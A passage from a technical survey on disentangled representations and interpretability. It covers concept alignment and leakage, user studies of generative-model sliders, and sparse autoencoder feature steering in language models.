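A linear regressor would reveal the problem with latent B, whose correlation with size is only about 0.09. Marconato and colleagues point out that if a linear regressor predicts every concept accurately and uses each latent for only one of them, the code must be monotonic as well as disentangled. But a code can be both and still fail this test, because a straight line can't fully fit a latent that rises along a curve, as A does. They therefore recommend measuring disentanglement and monotonicity separately. Interventions can test for mixing, and a rank correlation can check whether larger changes in a concept go with larger changes in the latents.

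Alignment also reduces the work of matching names to latents. If a code is not aligned, matching l of a person's yes-or-no concepts may take up to 2ˡ labelled examples, even if the code contains all the information about them. One intervention per concept is enough with an aligned code, so ten concepts take ten interventions rather than up to 1,024 labelled examples.

### Real factors without names

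Whitney's hypothetical latent for share prices, which combines public opinion, consumer confidence and the odds of an interest rate rise, has a different problem. It could track a real factor in the market perfectly and in the right order, and so be disentangled with respect to the world's factors. But it would still be entangled with respect to the concepts of an investor who thinks about the three quantities separately, because a change in any one of them changes the latent.

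Whitney also explains that pictures and sounds seldom cause this trouble because people are very good at working out what generates them and already tend to think about them in disentangled terms. Whitney writes that the link between disentanglement and interpretability "only holds for datasets which are similar to human experience". As an extreme case, Whitney imagines videos in which every pixel changes hue between frames by an amount that increases with the length of the Arabic word for the object shown at that pixel. The most disentangled code for these videos would match that rule exactly, but most people would find a table of English object names and colour changes easier to read.

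### Blends that people can follow

The scrambled latent and the share-price latent show that disentanglement is not sufficient for interpretability. It is not strictly necessary either. Suppose a code records a sprite's position along the two diagonals of the picture instead of horizontally and vertically. Each latent mixes two factors, horizontal and vertical position, but people could still interpret the code, much as they can read a map turned by 45 degrees.

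Marconato and colleagues handle such cases by grouping concepts into blocks. A code may blend concepts only within a block, and the person must be able to predict how the blend behaves and work back from it to the concepts. Distance and direction from the centre would be an acceptable blend of the two coordinates. Blocks also help where the simple definition is too strict. A square, an ellipse and a heart have no natural order, so monotonicity makes little sense for shape, but a block of three on-off latents is easy to read. Rotation stored as a sine and a cosine also needs a block, because each rises and falls during a full turn.

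Some blends are reversible but hard to follow. If a block combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky, a user would struggle to work out how they were mixed. Even two coordinates of position can become unreadable if the code warps the plane in a complicated way. Marconato and colleagues regard the compatibility of concepts as a psychological matter that depends on a person's knowledge and cognitive limits, and suggest assessing it with user studies.

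They do not consider perfect alignment necessary. People communicate successfully with words they understand slightly differently, and a model that judges whether apples are ripe needs its "red" to match the reader's, but not its "blue". Alignment is also not sufficient, because a reader may be inattentive or overwhelmed by too much information.

Mismatched causal beliefs can also cause misunderstandings. Suppose a person knows that heating metal changes its colour, while a machine has an aligned latent for temperature and another for colour but no link between them in its causal model. The person expects that changing the temperature latent will also change the colour latent. The colour latent stays the same, so the prediction fails even though both latents are correctly named.

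### Concept leakage

Labelling the concepts during training doesn't guarantee alignment, because a labelled latent can still contain information about a different concept, a problem called concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with dSprites. A researcher trains an encoder to predict shape and size, using correct labels for both, on images in which the sprite is always in the centre. The researcher then freezes the encoder and moves the sprites towards the top-right or bottom-left corner. A second model has to predict which corner is closer, using only the shape and size latents. Shape and size are unrelated to the answer, so if the second model does better than chance, the latents contain information about position.

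Full labels do not prevent this because they specify only the value a latent should take on the training pictures and do not limit what else may affect it. In the sprite example, position never varied during training, so training did not penalise an encoder whose size latent shifts when the sprite is off-centre.

Leakage can also occur on familiar data. Havasi and colleagues (2022) considered a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "tail" and "fur". Suppose it reports 0.91 for a cat's tail and 0.97 for a dog's. Both numbers correctly indicate a tail, but the difference between them reveals the species. Havasi and colleagues attribute leakage to storing yes-or-no concepts as continuous numbers. Marconato and colleagues reply that the underlying fault is that the latents are not insulated from other factors, since an aligned latent for "tail" would not respond to whatever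 else distinguishes cats from dogs. Removing correlations between the concepts does not solve the problem either. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which leakage remained significant afterward when the model learned the concepts and the task together.

In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a latent for "red" also responds to a few blue objects, and the model classifies one of them as positive because of that response. An explanation based on this latent would wrongly attribute the classification to the object being red.

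They measure leakage by comparing the best possible predictions of an answer with and without the latents, where the answer depends only on factors that the latents are supposed to ignore. They prove that leakage is zero if the latents contain no information about those factors. They also assert the converse, but the inequality they cite (the data-processing inequality) runs in the opposite direction. A test of this kind can reveal leakage but cannot rule it out. For example, if a size latent also varies with the sprite's distance from the centre, it contains information about position, but the corner test would find no leakage because the two corners are equally far from the centre.

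### Whether leakage is always bad

Much of the debate concerns concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then use them to predict the answer. They are attractive because a person can correct a mistaken concept and see the answer change. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains how this is undermined by leakage, which is extra information hidden in the predicted concept values. Correcting a concept replaces its predicted value with the intended one, which removes the extra information. If the answer depended on that information, a true correction can make the answer worse.

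*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model that has no concept for scales can't reliably identify reptiles unless it gets information about scales in some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, using only 22 of the 112 available attributes. A model restricted to those attributes identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model that also had 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73.3% correctly and recognised the named attributes about equally well.

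The leaky model also used the named attributes in much the same way as the model without the extra numbers. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two models without the extra numbers, trained from different random starts, shared 4.5. These results required a penalty during training for wrong answers given when every named concept had its true value. Without the penalty, the overlap fell to 2.0, and several kinds of leaky model hardly improved when given corrections.

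The experiment shows that a model can receive extra information and still respond sensibly to its named concepts. But it used numerical proxies and did not test whether people could predict the model's answers. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) requires that fixing the concepts should fix the output, and the leaky model fails this requirement. It could assign two birds with the same 22 attributes to different species because of unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. At best it explains as much as the leaky model, and it is far less accurate.

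Part of this disagreement comes from using one word for two situations. In the first, information about blue objects affects the latent for "red", so the label is misleading. In the second, the information travels through separate, unlabelled numbers, so "red" can still mean red, and the explanation is incomplete but not false. Concept alignment rules out the first situation for the latents a person reads. It does not apply to the unlabelled numbers, although they limit how well the person can predict the answer.

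### Interpretable to whom

If interpretability depends on the reader's concepts, nobody can certify a model as interpretable for everyone, and a developer might choose a reader whose concepts happen to suit the model. Marconato and colleagues accept that interpretability is subjective, because communication always takes place with someone. A claim that a model is interpretable is therefore incomplete unless it names the reader. Whether the claim holds for that reader is still a matter of fact, just as a manual in Finnish is clear to people who read Finnish and useless to others. Once the reader's concepts are specified, an experiment can test whether a latent matches one of them.

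The intended user affects where concept labels should come from. Labels from crowd workers or online collections may attach a familiar word to a meaning that a particular expert would reject. Marconato and colleagues suggest training first on general labels, then adjusting the model with a smaller number of labels from the intended user. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) also defines concept alignment in relation to a target user, as finding the model parameters that best fit a given set of concept labels. A doctor's labels could therefore lead to a different model than a patient's.

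*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rival definition that also defines interpretability relative to a person but uses a different test. The person translates the model's inputs into their own terms, works out the answer, and compares it with a translation of the model's answer. If the two agree for every input, the model is interpretable to that person, and if they agree for only some, it is partly interpretable. Barbiero and colleagues say that this definition requires fewer assumptions about structure than the causal framework.

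Their definition is also more permissive. Latent B would meet it for someone with the six-column table, because the table translates each value correctly. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that any function is in principle interpretable, given a suitable translation and user, and that some users may still not find it easy to understand. Testing every input is also impractical, since even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white picture has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. To make the test manageable, they compress the inputs into a small set of concepts and require a sound translation for each, which brings back something close to concept alignment.

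Even when a model's concepts match the user's, the user may not be able to follow its reasoning. *The Standard Interpretable Model* treats this alignment as one of several premises, and also requires the model to combine concepts only in ways that the user can feasibly reason about. A rule with hundreds of interacting conditions would fail this requirement even if every word in it were clear. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) describes choosing a simpler type of model as neither necessary nor sufficient for users to understand the model, and notes that two users may understand the same concept differently while a third may not know it at all.

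### Readers who learn new concepts

People can also learn new concepts, so the reader's vocabulary need not stay fixed. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words for each other's concepts. Its best evidence is a study by Schut and colleagues (2023), who extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

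A familiar name can also hide how a machine's concept differs from the human one. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model whose activity correlates with whether a text is positive or negative. They would rename it as a reminder that the two concepts only partly overlap. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers taught language models new words from examples and had the models define them.

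New words would help some of the readers in the earlier examples more than others. Whitney's investor could learn from experience what raises and lowers the combined latent, and name it. A colour-blind observer can learn how other people use "red" and "green" but still can't check the latent against the picture.

Sometimes the reader's existing concepts are the obstacle to interpretation. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes locations by their distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. On the surface of a globe with a radius of 1, the two distances do always add up to π. Halfway to the centre, measured along a smaller sphere, they add up to π/2, so a traveller who descends can get closer to both poles at once. The flat-earther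 could easily read latents aligned with the two distances, but couldn't make sense of their behaviour without the concept of depth.

Parisini and colleagues look for such gaps by comparing the known concepts with features that a network has found without labels. Two known concepts are "frustrated" if the relation between them conflicts with their relations to a hidden feature. Here the two distances are negatively related, but depth reduces both, which would suggest a positive relation. In 50 simulations of each world, measured frustration was significantly higher on the round Earth than on the flat one when features were weighted by their effect on the model's prediction (p = 0.005), but not when they were unweighted (p = 0.12). In experiments with language and images, adding the missing concept to an interpretable model changed how it represented the concepts it already had.

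## Studies of whether people understand disentangled models better

One way to measure interpretability is to have people use a representation to do a task. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed participants two pictures from the same model. One was a fixed target, and participants tried to make the other match it by moving a set of sliders, one per latent. Ross and colleagues expected people to do this faster and more reliably when they understood what the sliders did.

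### Matching a target with sliders

The team used dSprites and their own dataset, Sinelines, in which each curve is the sum of a straight line and a wave. Sinelines has five factors: the slope and height of the line, and the amplitude, frequency and phase of the wave. For each dataset, they compared three models with five latents each. The entangled model was an ordinary autoencoder, the "ground-truth" model had the true factors as its latents, and they expected the third, a VAE, to fall between the two. The ground-truth model for dSprites was a decoder that had learned to draw a picture from its factors, and for Sinelines it was the formula for the curve.

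This stage involved 90 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only 30 used the sliders, 15 on each dataset, while the other 60 did a guessing task. Each slider user tried five targets with each of the three models, in random order. A target counted as solved at 90% agreement, and people could skip it after actively trying for 30 seconds.

| Data | Model | Disentanglement score | Completion rate | Difficulty (1 to 7) | Reconstruction error |
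|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Completion rises on both datasets with the disentanglement score, which is the entropy-based one from Eastwood and Williams. The difference in completion between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model remained significant after a strict correction for the team's 435 statistical tests, which lowered the threshold to p = 0.00011. The VAE's differences from the other two were marginal. Three models per dataset are enough to show that completion rises with the score, but too few to show the shape of the relation. On dSprites, more than half of the gain in completion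 came between scores of 0.14 and 0.40.

Before this, three graduate students had tried the tasks while thinking aloud. One of them, using the ground-truth model for dSprites, named shape, size, rotation and both coordinates of position while working on the first target, but couldn't tell what the autoencoder's sliders did. The student recognised that two of the VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally, but still found this confusing and had to experiment. So a code that stores position along the diagonals may be harder to use than a map turned by 45 degrees, although this VAE's diagonals were also nonlinear.

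Besides being more disentangled than the other models, the ground-truth models have latents that are properties people chose and named when they designed the data, and most of these latents change in a regular order. The experiment therefore compares a code close to full concept alignment with codes that are not. A model whose size latent ran through the sizes in a scrambled order could have the same perfect disentanglement score, but Ross and colleagues did not test one.

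### Why guessing from still pictures failed

In the guessing task, a participant saw one picture or curve and had to say whether a particular latent was low, medium or high. Half of the participants could consult latent traversals, the rows of pictures researchers usually use to present a disentangled model. The others saw examples grouped by whether the latent was low, medium or high. Everyone learned after each answer whether it was correct.

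No difference between the models met the corrected significance threshold on any measure. With groups of examples from dSprites, people answered 75% of questions correctly for the ground-truth model and 61% for the autoencoder. But on Sinelines, they answered 81% correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the ground-truth model (p = 0.003), and also rated the autoencoder as easier.

People could answer these questions without understanding the latent, by finding the group that looked most like the picture they were shown. One participant called this "blind trust" in visual matching. Matching was sometimes trivial with the autoencoder on Sinelines, because the curves within its "low" and "high" groups varied so little.

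Some of the true factors, by contrast, are hard to read from still pictures. A wave with a phase near zero looks almost the same as one shifted by nearly a full cycle, yet the correct answers are "low" and "high". Rotation in dSprites has the same problem, and accuracy on such factors fell to about a third, the level of random guessing. Frequency is hard to judge when the wave is so shallow that it looks straight. The layout of the pictures also affected accuracy. In the dSprites traversals, people struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures, but almost always got vertical position right.

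The slider task avoids the problem with phase and rotation because participants match a picture instead of giving the value of a latent. If two settings produce the same curve, both are correct. The task also shows how the latents work together, which a traversal of one latent can't do.

### Handwritten digits

The experiment on MNIST digits tested whether methods designed for disentangling also help with data that have no list of true factors. Each of the 105 participants used one of seven models on seven targets, with 15 people per model. The required agreement was 75%, and people could skip a target after 45 seconds. The models included an autoencoder, a VAE, InfoGAN and a β-TCVAE, which is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence among the latents. Another was a β-TCVAE trained with the digit labels, whose users could choose the digit with a row of unmarked buttons and had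 five sliders for everything else.

| Model with five continuous latents or codes | Completion rate | Difficulty (1 to 7) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 0.40 | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 | 5.7 | not measured |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 0.73 | 3.4 | 20.8 |

With ten latents instead of five, average completion hardly changed, at 0.35 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the model with digit labels. But the median autoencoder user solved only one in seven targets, down from three in seven.

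These averages leave out anyone who solved no targets. Ross and colleagues had to recruit 156 people to keep 105. They kept 88% of those who used the ten-latent model with digit labels, but only 42% of those who used the ten-latent autoencoder. Counting the excluded people as having solved nothing would lower the completion rates to about 0.62 and 0.15, so the exclusions probably made the gap look smaller in this comparison. Several users of InfoGAN and the model with digit labels never realised that they could press the buttons. The rule was also meant to remove such people if they solved nothing, which could favour the models with buttons.

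Ten students also did the digit task while thinking aloud, each with an autoencoder, a β-TCVAE and the version with digit labels. They could write a name next to each control. For the autoencoder with five latents, they wrote few names, and no latent received more than one. For the model with five latents and digit labels, four of the five users named the buttons "number", "digit" or "class", and the names for one slider all referred to rotation or skew. The names for the β-TCVAE were less consistent, and several described one digit turning into another, such as "6-7". The experimenters themselves judged which names agreed.

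When the models had five latents, participants rated their understanding of the model with digit labels at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for the autoencoder. With ten latents, the rating for the model with digit labels fell to 2.4. No one claimed to understand any of the digit models completely. Eight of the ten participants complained that the agreement percentage on the screen did not match how similar the digits looked to them.

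### Understanding or a smaller search

A higher completion rate may not reflect better understanding. Every target comes from the model, so some setting of the sliders always reproduces it. If a model can produce only a narrow range of pictures, most settings give similar results, and a person moving the sliders at random will soon come close to the target. Ross and colleagues raise this possibility and use reconstruction error as a rough guide to a model's range, since a model that can produce more varied pictures should reproduce the original data more accurately.

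Some of their figures fit this explanation. On dSprites, completion rate and reconstruction error rise together across the three models. On the digits, the autoencoder and the VAE have similar errors and completion rates, while the β-TCVAE has a much higher error and a higher completion rate. But the size of the search can't explain two other results. The ground-truth model for Sinelines reproduces its data perfectly and still has the highest completion rate, and digit labels lowered the β-TCVAE's error while raising its completion rate.

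The students' comments also suggest that understanding mattered. When they knew what the sliders did, they could set each in turn in a single pass; otherwise, they nudged one slider at a time and watched whether the agreement percentage rose. One student said this was mindless enough that they could "hold a conversation" while doing it. Performance also improved most consistently from the early to the late targets for the ground-truth models and the model with digit labels. Random search alone would not explain this pattern.

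In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) had 138 people match faces from a single generative model, using between one and ten sliders. Adding small preview pictures along each slider made people's movements more purposeful, but the team found no evidence that the previews made people faster or more accurate. More sliders made the task harder and increased the number of actions people took, so comparisons between models need to use similar numbers of controls. Ross and colleagues mostly did this, and their model with digit labels was the easiest of the digit models even though its buttons gave users an extra control.

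### What the digit labels leave open

The digit experiment supports unsupervised disentangling less than the difference between 0.38 and 0.73 suggests, because the best model had received human labels for the most important property of each picture, which digit it shows. All ten students remarked in some way on being able to choose the number. The result shows that people do better when a model has a separate control for something they can already name, as concept alignment would predict. It doesn't show that a method without labels would find such a control.

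The β-TCVAE without labels is the more relevant case. Its completion rate of 0.62 is well above the autoencoder's 0.38, but a simple t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.01, far above the corrected threshold of 0.00011. The team also summed the distance between each user's picture and the target over the whole attempt. On this measure, the β-TCVAE had a slightly worse average than the autoencoder, because of a few extreme cases, but a better median. Eight of the ten students found the β-TCVAE easier to understand than the autoencoder. Its range of pictures also seems to be smaller, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from separated latents.

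Labels and disentangling may also work together. Eight students found the sliders of the model with digit labels at least partly understandable, even though the labels did not cover slant or thickness. Perhaps the penalty on dependence works better once the digit has its own control, or perhaps removing the digit would make any model's remaining latents easier to understand. The experiment did not include an autoencoder with the same labels but no such penalty, which would have helped decide between these explanations.

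### Recommendation models and a score without readers

*Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about the link, without using human participants. It examined five models that learn a representation of each user from what that user has bought, watched, visited or read. One was a simple matrix factorisation, which represents users and items as short lists of numbers. The other four were autoencoders, including a β-VAE and MacridVAE, a model designed to separate users' intentions. The four datasets covered CDs on Amazon, films on MovieLens, businesses on Yelp and children's books on Goodreads.

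None of these datasets has true factors, so the team built them from item categories. For three of the datasets, they grouped the 100 most popular tags into 20 clusters, and a user had the factor for a cluster if at least half of their items fell into it. For Goodreads, they used readers' bookshelves in the same way. They then trained a classifier to predict each factor from the latents and calculated disentanglement and completeness.

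Dervishaj and colleagues scored interpretability with LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. They averaged each latent's contributions over all users and measured how much these averages differed between classifiers. The score is high when different factors depend on different latents. Its correlation with disentanglement ranged from 0.51 to 0.95. Disentanglement had no consistent relation to recommendation quality.

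The correlation is partly built into the measures. When disentanglement is perfect, no two classifiers use the same latent, so the interpretability score is also at its maximum. Conversely, if no two classifiers share a latent, each latent has at most one factor, so disentanglement is perfect. The two scores estimate importance in different ways, so they may not agree exactly, but both are high for nearly the same pattern. Both can stay just as high when a latent's values are in scrambled order. The result is weak evidence about whether a shopper or an engineer could understand the latents.

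Dervishaj and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier disentanglement scores. One paper had reported 0.745 for a β-VAE on the film data, but they obtained 0.188. They tried other classifiers and contacted the paper's authors, who did not make their code available. Matrix factorisation, which has no special mechanism for disentangling, had the highest disentanglement on two of the four datasets, while MacridVAE had the highest on only one.

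### When further separation makes content harder to read

In models that separate content from style, more separation does not always make the content easier to read. In *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement*, Liu, Thermos and colleagues (2021) studied three image models. One translates street scenes between visual domains, one outlines parts of the heart in medical scans, and one locates body parts in fashion photographs. All three store content as a stack of maps, called channels, that preserve the layout of the picture, and store style as a list of numbers. The researchers removed or replaced components of each model and measured the correlation between content and style. A lower correlation means more separation.

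Changing the fashion model's decoder lowered this correlation from 0.65 to 0.25 in one version and 0.36 in another. These versions also located body parts less accurately, scoring 0.58 and 0.64 instead of 0.71, and Liu and colleagues considered the versions' content less interpretable. The heart model's content is normally restricted to strictly black-and-white maps. Without that restriction, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.44, but information about the same structures spread over several channels.

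Liu and colleagues conclude that separation has a "sweet spot" and that more is not always better. Their results for readability suggest a different explanation, because some versions with less separation also had less readable content. Readability seems to depend on whether the model forces each channel to hold one object or body part. A model can separate content from style very well and still spread the content across its channels.

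They counted content as interpretable when distinct objects appeared in separate channels, which they judged by looking at pictures of the channels rather than by running a user study. Other readers might care more about whether they can name an outline or use it to find a fault in a scan.

### Perceptual simplicity

The impossibility theorem shows that statistical independence isn't enough to distinguish a readable pair of latents from a rotated version of the same pair, though people can often tell them apart. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, illustrate this with rendered rooms in which one latent controls the colour of the wall and another the colour of the floor. After a 45-degree rotation, each latent changes both colours. Zhu and colleagues propose that interpretable latents usually produce perceptually simple changes, and that a computer can detect such changes without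 labels.

They move along a latent in small steps and use an image-recognition network to estimate how different each picture looks from the one before. In the example with the rooms, the total difference was lowest when each latent controlled one colour. This may be because a step of length 1 along an original axis changes one colour by 1, while the same step along the rotated axis changes both by about 0.71. If the network's estimates for the two colours add up, the total is about 1.41 instead of 1.

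Zhu and colleagues turned this into a score and calculated it for 1,800 models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites. Its rank correlation with the disentanglement score was 0.44 across all the models and 0.72 among those that used more than four latents. The overall correlation was lower partly because some models encoded only a few factors, and these models look simple because they omit so much. Excluding them requires some idea of how many factors there should be, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that measures of image quality could also identify them.

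No people took part, however, so the 0.72 describes agreement between two computed scores. The recognition network also responds more to changes in what a picture depicts than to changes in saturation, so on photographs of faces it gave a very low value to a latent for colour saturation. Zhu and colleagues accept that an unsupervised model can't settle every choice, such as whether to describe colour by amounts of red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness.

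### Newer studies with people

Recent experiments with human participants are mostly small, and they tend to compare interfaces or explanations instead of more and less disentangled models. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 students to match pictures of wild animals using two interfaces to the same generative model. The GANSlider interface had eight sliders that applied to the whole range of pictures. The new interface let people first choose a neighbourhood of similar pictures and then adjust directions specific to it. Accuracy was similar, but participants took longer and needed more actions with the new interface. Several participants found sliders that changed more than one feature at a time harder to interpret, as one would expect if entanglement makes a code harder to use. The study did not vary entanglement on its own, however, so its evidence on this point is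 limited to questionnaire comments.

People may also disagree about what kind of property a dimension represents. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), 432 people judged whether dimensions extracted from many vision models reflected meaning, visual appearance, both or neither. The researchers measured reliability by comparing the majority answers of two halves of the raters. Raters agreed more about which dimensions were uninterpretable, reflecting neither meaning nor appearance (median reliability 0.77), than about which reflected meaning (0.43), appearance (0.49) or both (0.35).

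*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing disentanglement itself. The researchers take models trained on pictures and text and rotate the axes of the finished representation so that about ten large numbers can approximate each picture's code. To make the word lists, they use the model's own text encoder to label each axis with the closest word from a fixed vocabulary.

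In one study, 23 people compared lists of five such words for eight pictures. They tended to prefer the lists from the rotated code to those from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. In another study, 22 people ticked the words they thought were relevant, and again they ticked more of the words from the rotated code.

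The most direct evidence comes from 21 people who rated captions for ten pictures. Captions from the rotated code did nearly as well as captions from the full representation. When the researchers kept only a few large numbers without rotating the axes first, most captions did not describe the picture. The choice of axes therefore affected how much useful information a short code could hold. But people can judge whether a caption fits a picture without knowing which latent contributed which word, or how changing that latent would change the caption. None of the three studies tested whether participants could predict or control the model's output.

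## Separated features inside language models

Ross and colleagues gave people models with five or ten latents, while a language model has hundreds or thousands of numbers at each step of its processing. Its training rewards predicting text, whether or not the model represents concepts separately. To find separate concepts, researchers usually leave the model unchanged and train a second network to translate its numbers into more readable ones.

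### Why neurons mix concepts

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. A neuron is a single position in such a list. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) give the usual explanation, superposition. A layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

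Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three concepts as directions. French text is (1, 0), cooking is (0, 1) and law is (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron responds to both French text and law, so its value alone isn't enough to tell which is present. The values of both neurons are usually enough, as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the sharing by giving each concept its own feature. From the activations x, it computes features fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ). It then reconstructs the activations as x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b, where dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds. The standard version minimises

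‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

so it pays for reconstruction errors and also for active features. Another version, Top-K, keeps only the k most active features and sets the rest to zero.

In the example, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations (0.71, 0.71) with the law feature at 1, or with the French and cooking features at 0.71 each. The penalty is 1 for law and 1.42 for the pair, so the autoencoder uses law. It also uses law, this time wrongly, when the text is a French recipe with activations (1, 1), because the law feature alone reproduces them with a penalty of 1.41, while the correct pair has a penalty of 2. The method works only if concepts that share neurons rarely occur together.

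A disentangled model such as a β-VAE is trained from the start to separate features in its latents. Its decoder receives only these latents, so they are the model's own representation. A sparse autoencoder instead describes a finished model, which still computes with its original activations. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that sparse autoencoder features are learned approximations, whereas neurons are parts of the model. A feature may therefore be faulty because the model mixes two concepts or because the autoencoder failed to separate them.

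Researchers want a separated feature to have three properties. Its activity should track only one concept in recorded data. Changing the feature should change only that concept in what the model does next. And a person should have a description of the feature that predicts when it will be active. Recent experiments have found that features often have some of these properties without the others, so having one is not reliable evidence of having the rest.

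### Four concepts in labelled sentences

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of separation on the same features. The researchers generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific.

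The team ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. They tried the standard ReLU version, Top-K, and SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts. They also tried sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences. This approach resembles learning from pairs of pictures, and it has a proof of identifiability that the ordinary designs lack. For comparison, the team used the labels to train probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from the activations.

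In some training sets, Mueller and colleagues made an unusually large share of the scientific sentences positive to test whether the features would confuse the two properties. Probes tracked the labels best until this correlation reached about 0.9. The shift autoencoders were the best or nearly the best of the methods without labels, and their performance held steady even when the correlation was perfect. The researchers recommend supervised methods for anyone who already knows which concepts to look for.

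All the autoencoders had high entropy-based scores for disentanglement and low ones for completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probe performance generally levelled off at about ten features, but with the ReLU autoencoders it had not levelled off even at 50. The disentanglement scores may be partly inflated, since Joshi and colleagues found that this score rises when a code has many more latents than factors. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the original activations also have far more dimensions than four concepts require but scored lower.

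### Steering one feature moves several concepts

These results suggest that steering a feature should affect only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that best tracked each value, such as "science" or "past tense", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed.

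Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in value j when the researchers steer the top feature for value i. They defined two ratios:

selectivity of feature i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

independence of value i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

Selectivity is a feature's intended effect divided by the sum of its side effects on other concepts. Independence is the effect of a value's own feature divided by the sum of the effects that other concepts' features have on that value. Both sums leave out values of the same concept, because making a text more scientific ought to make it less like news. They also leave out the intended effect, so the ratios can exceed 1. Of the eleven values, seven to nine belong to other concepts, so a feature that moved every value equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14.

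| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

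All of these averages are below 1. The ReLU autoencoder's selectivity on Gemma is 0.25, which means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. The features still do better than indiscriminate ones, and a few do much better. The best single feature had a selectivity of 1.29, and the most independent value scored 1.67.

One possible cause is that features interfere with each other, so the team also steered pairs of features together. If two features do not interact, their joint effect should equal the sum of their separate effects. For example, if a science feature raises "science" by 2 and "positive" by 1, and a positivity feature raises "positive" by 2 and "science" by 0.5, together they should raise "science" by 2.5 and "positive" by 3. The measured joint effects matched the sums of the separate effects almost exactly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 at steering strengths from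 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. The features therefore hardly interact, yet each one still changes the other's concept. These side effects are predictable, so an engineer could measure them in advance and allow for them.

Another possible cause is the choice of feature. Arad and colleagues had found earlier in 2025 that most features that detect a concept in the input don't control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with features chosen for their influence on the last layer. The effects were larger but, if anything, slightly less selective.

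The selectivity figures come from very strong steering, and weaker steering might affect other concepts less. The study also covers only four concepts in artificial sentences. Still, selectivity should be easier to achieve in simple sentences with perfect labels, so the poor results are more worrying for ordinary text.

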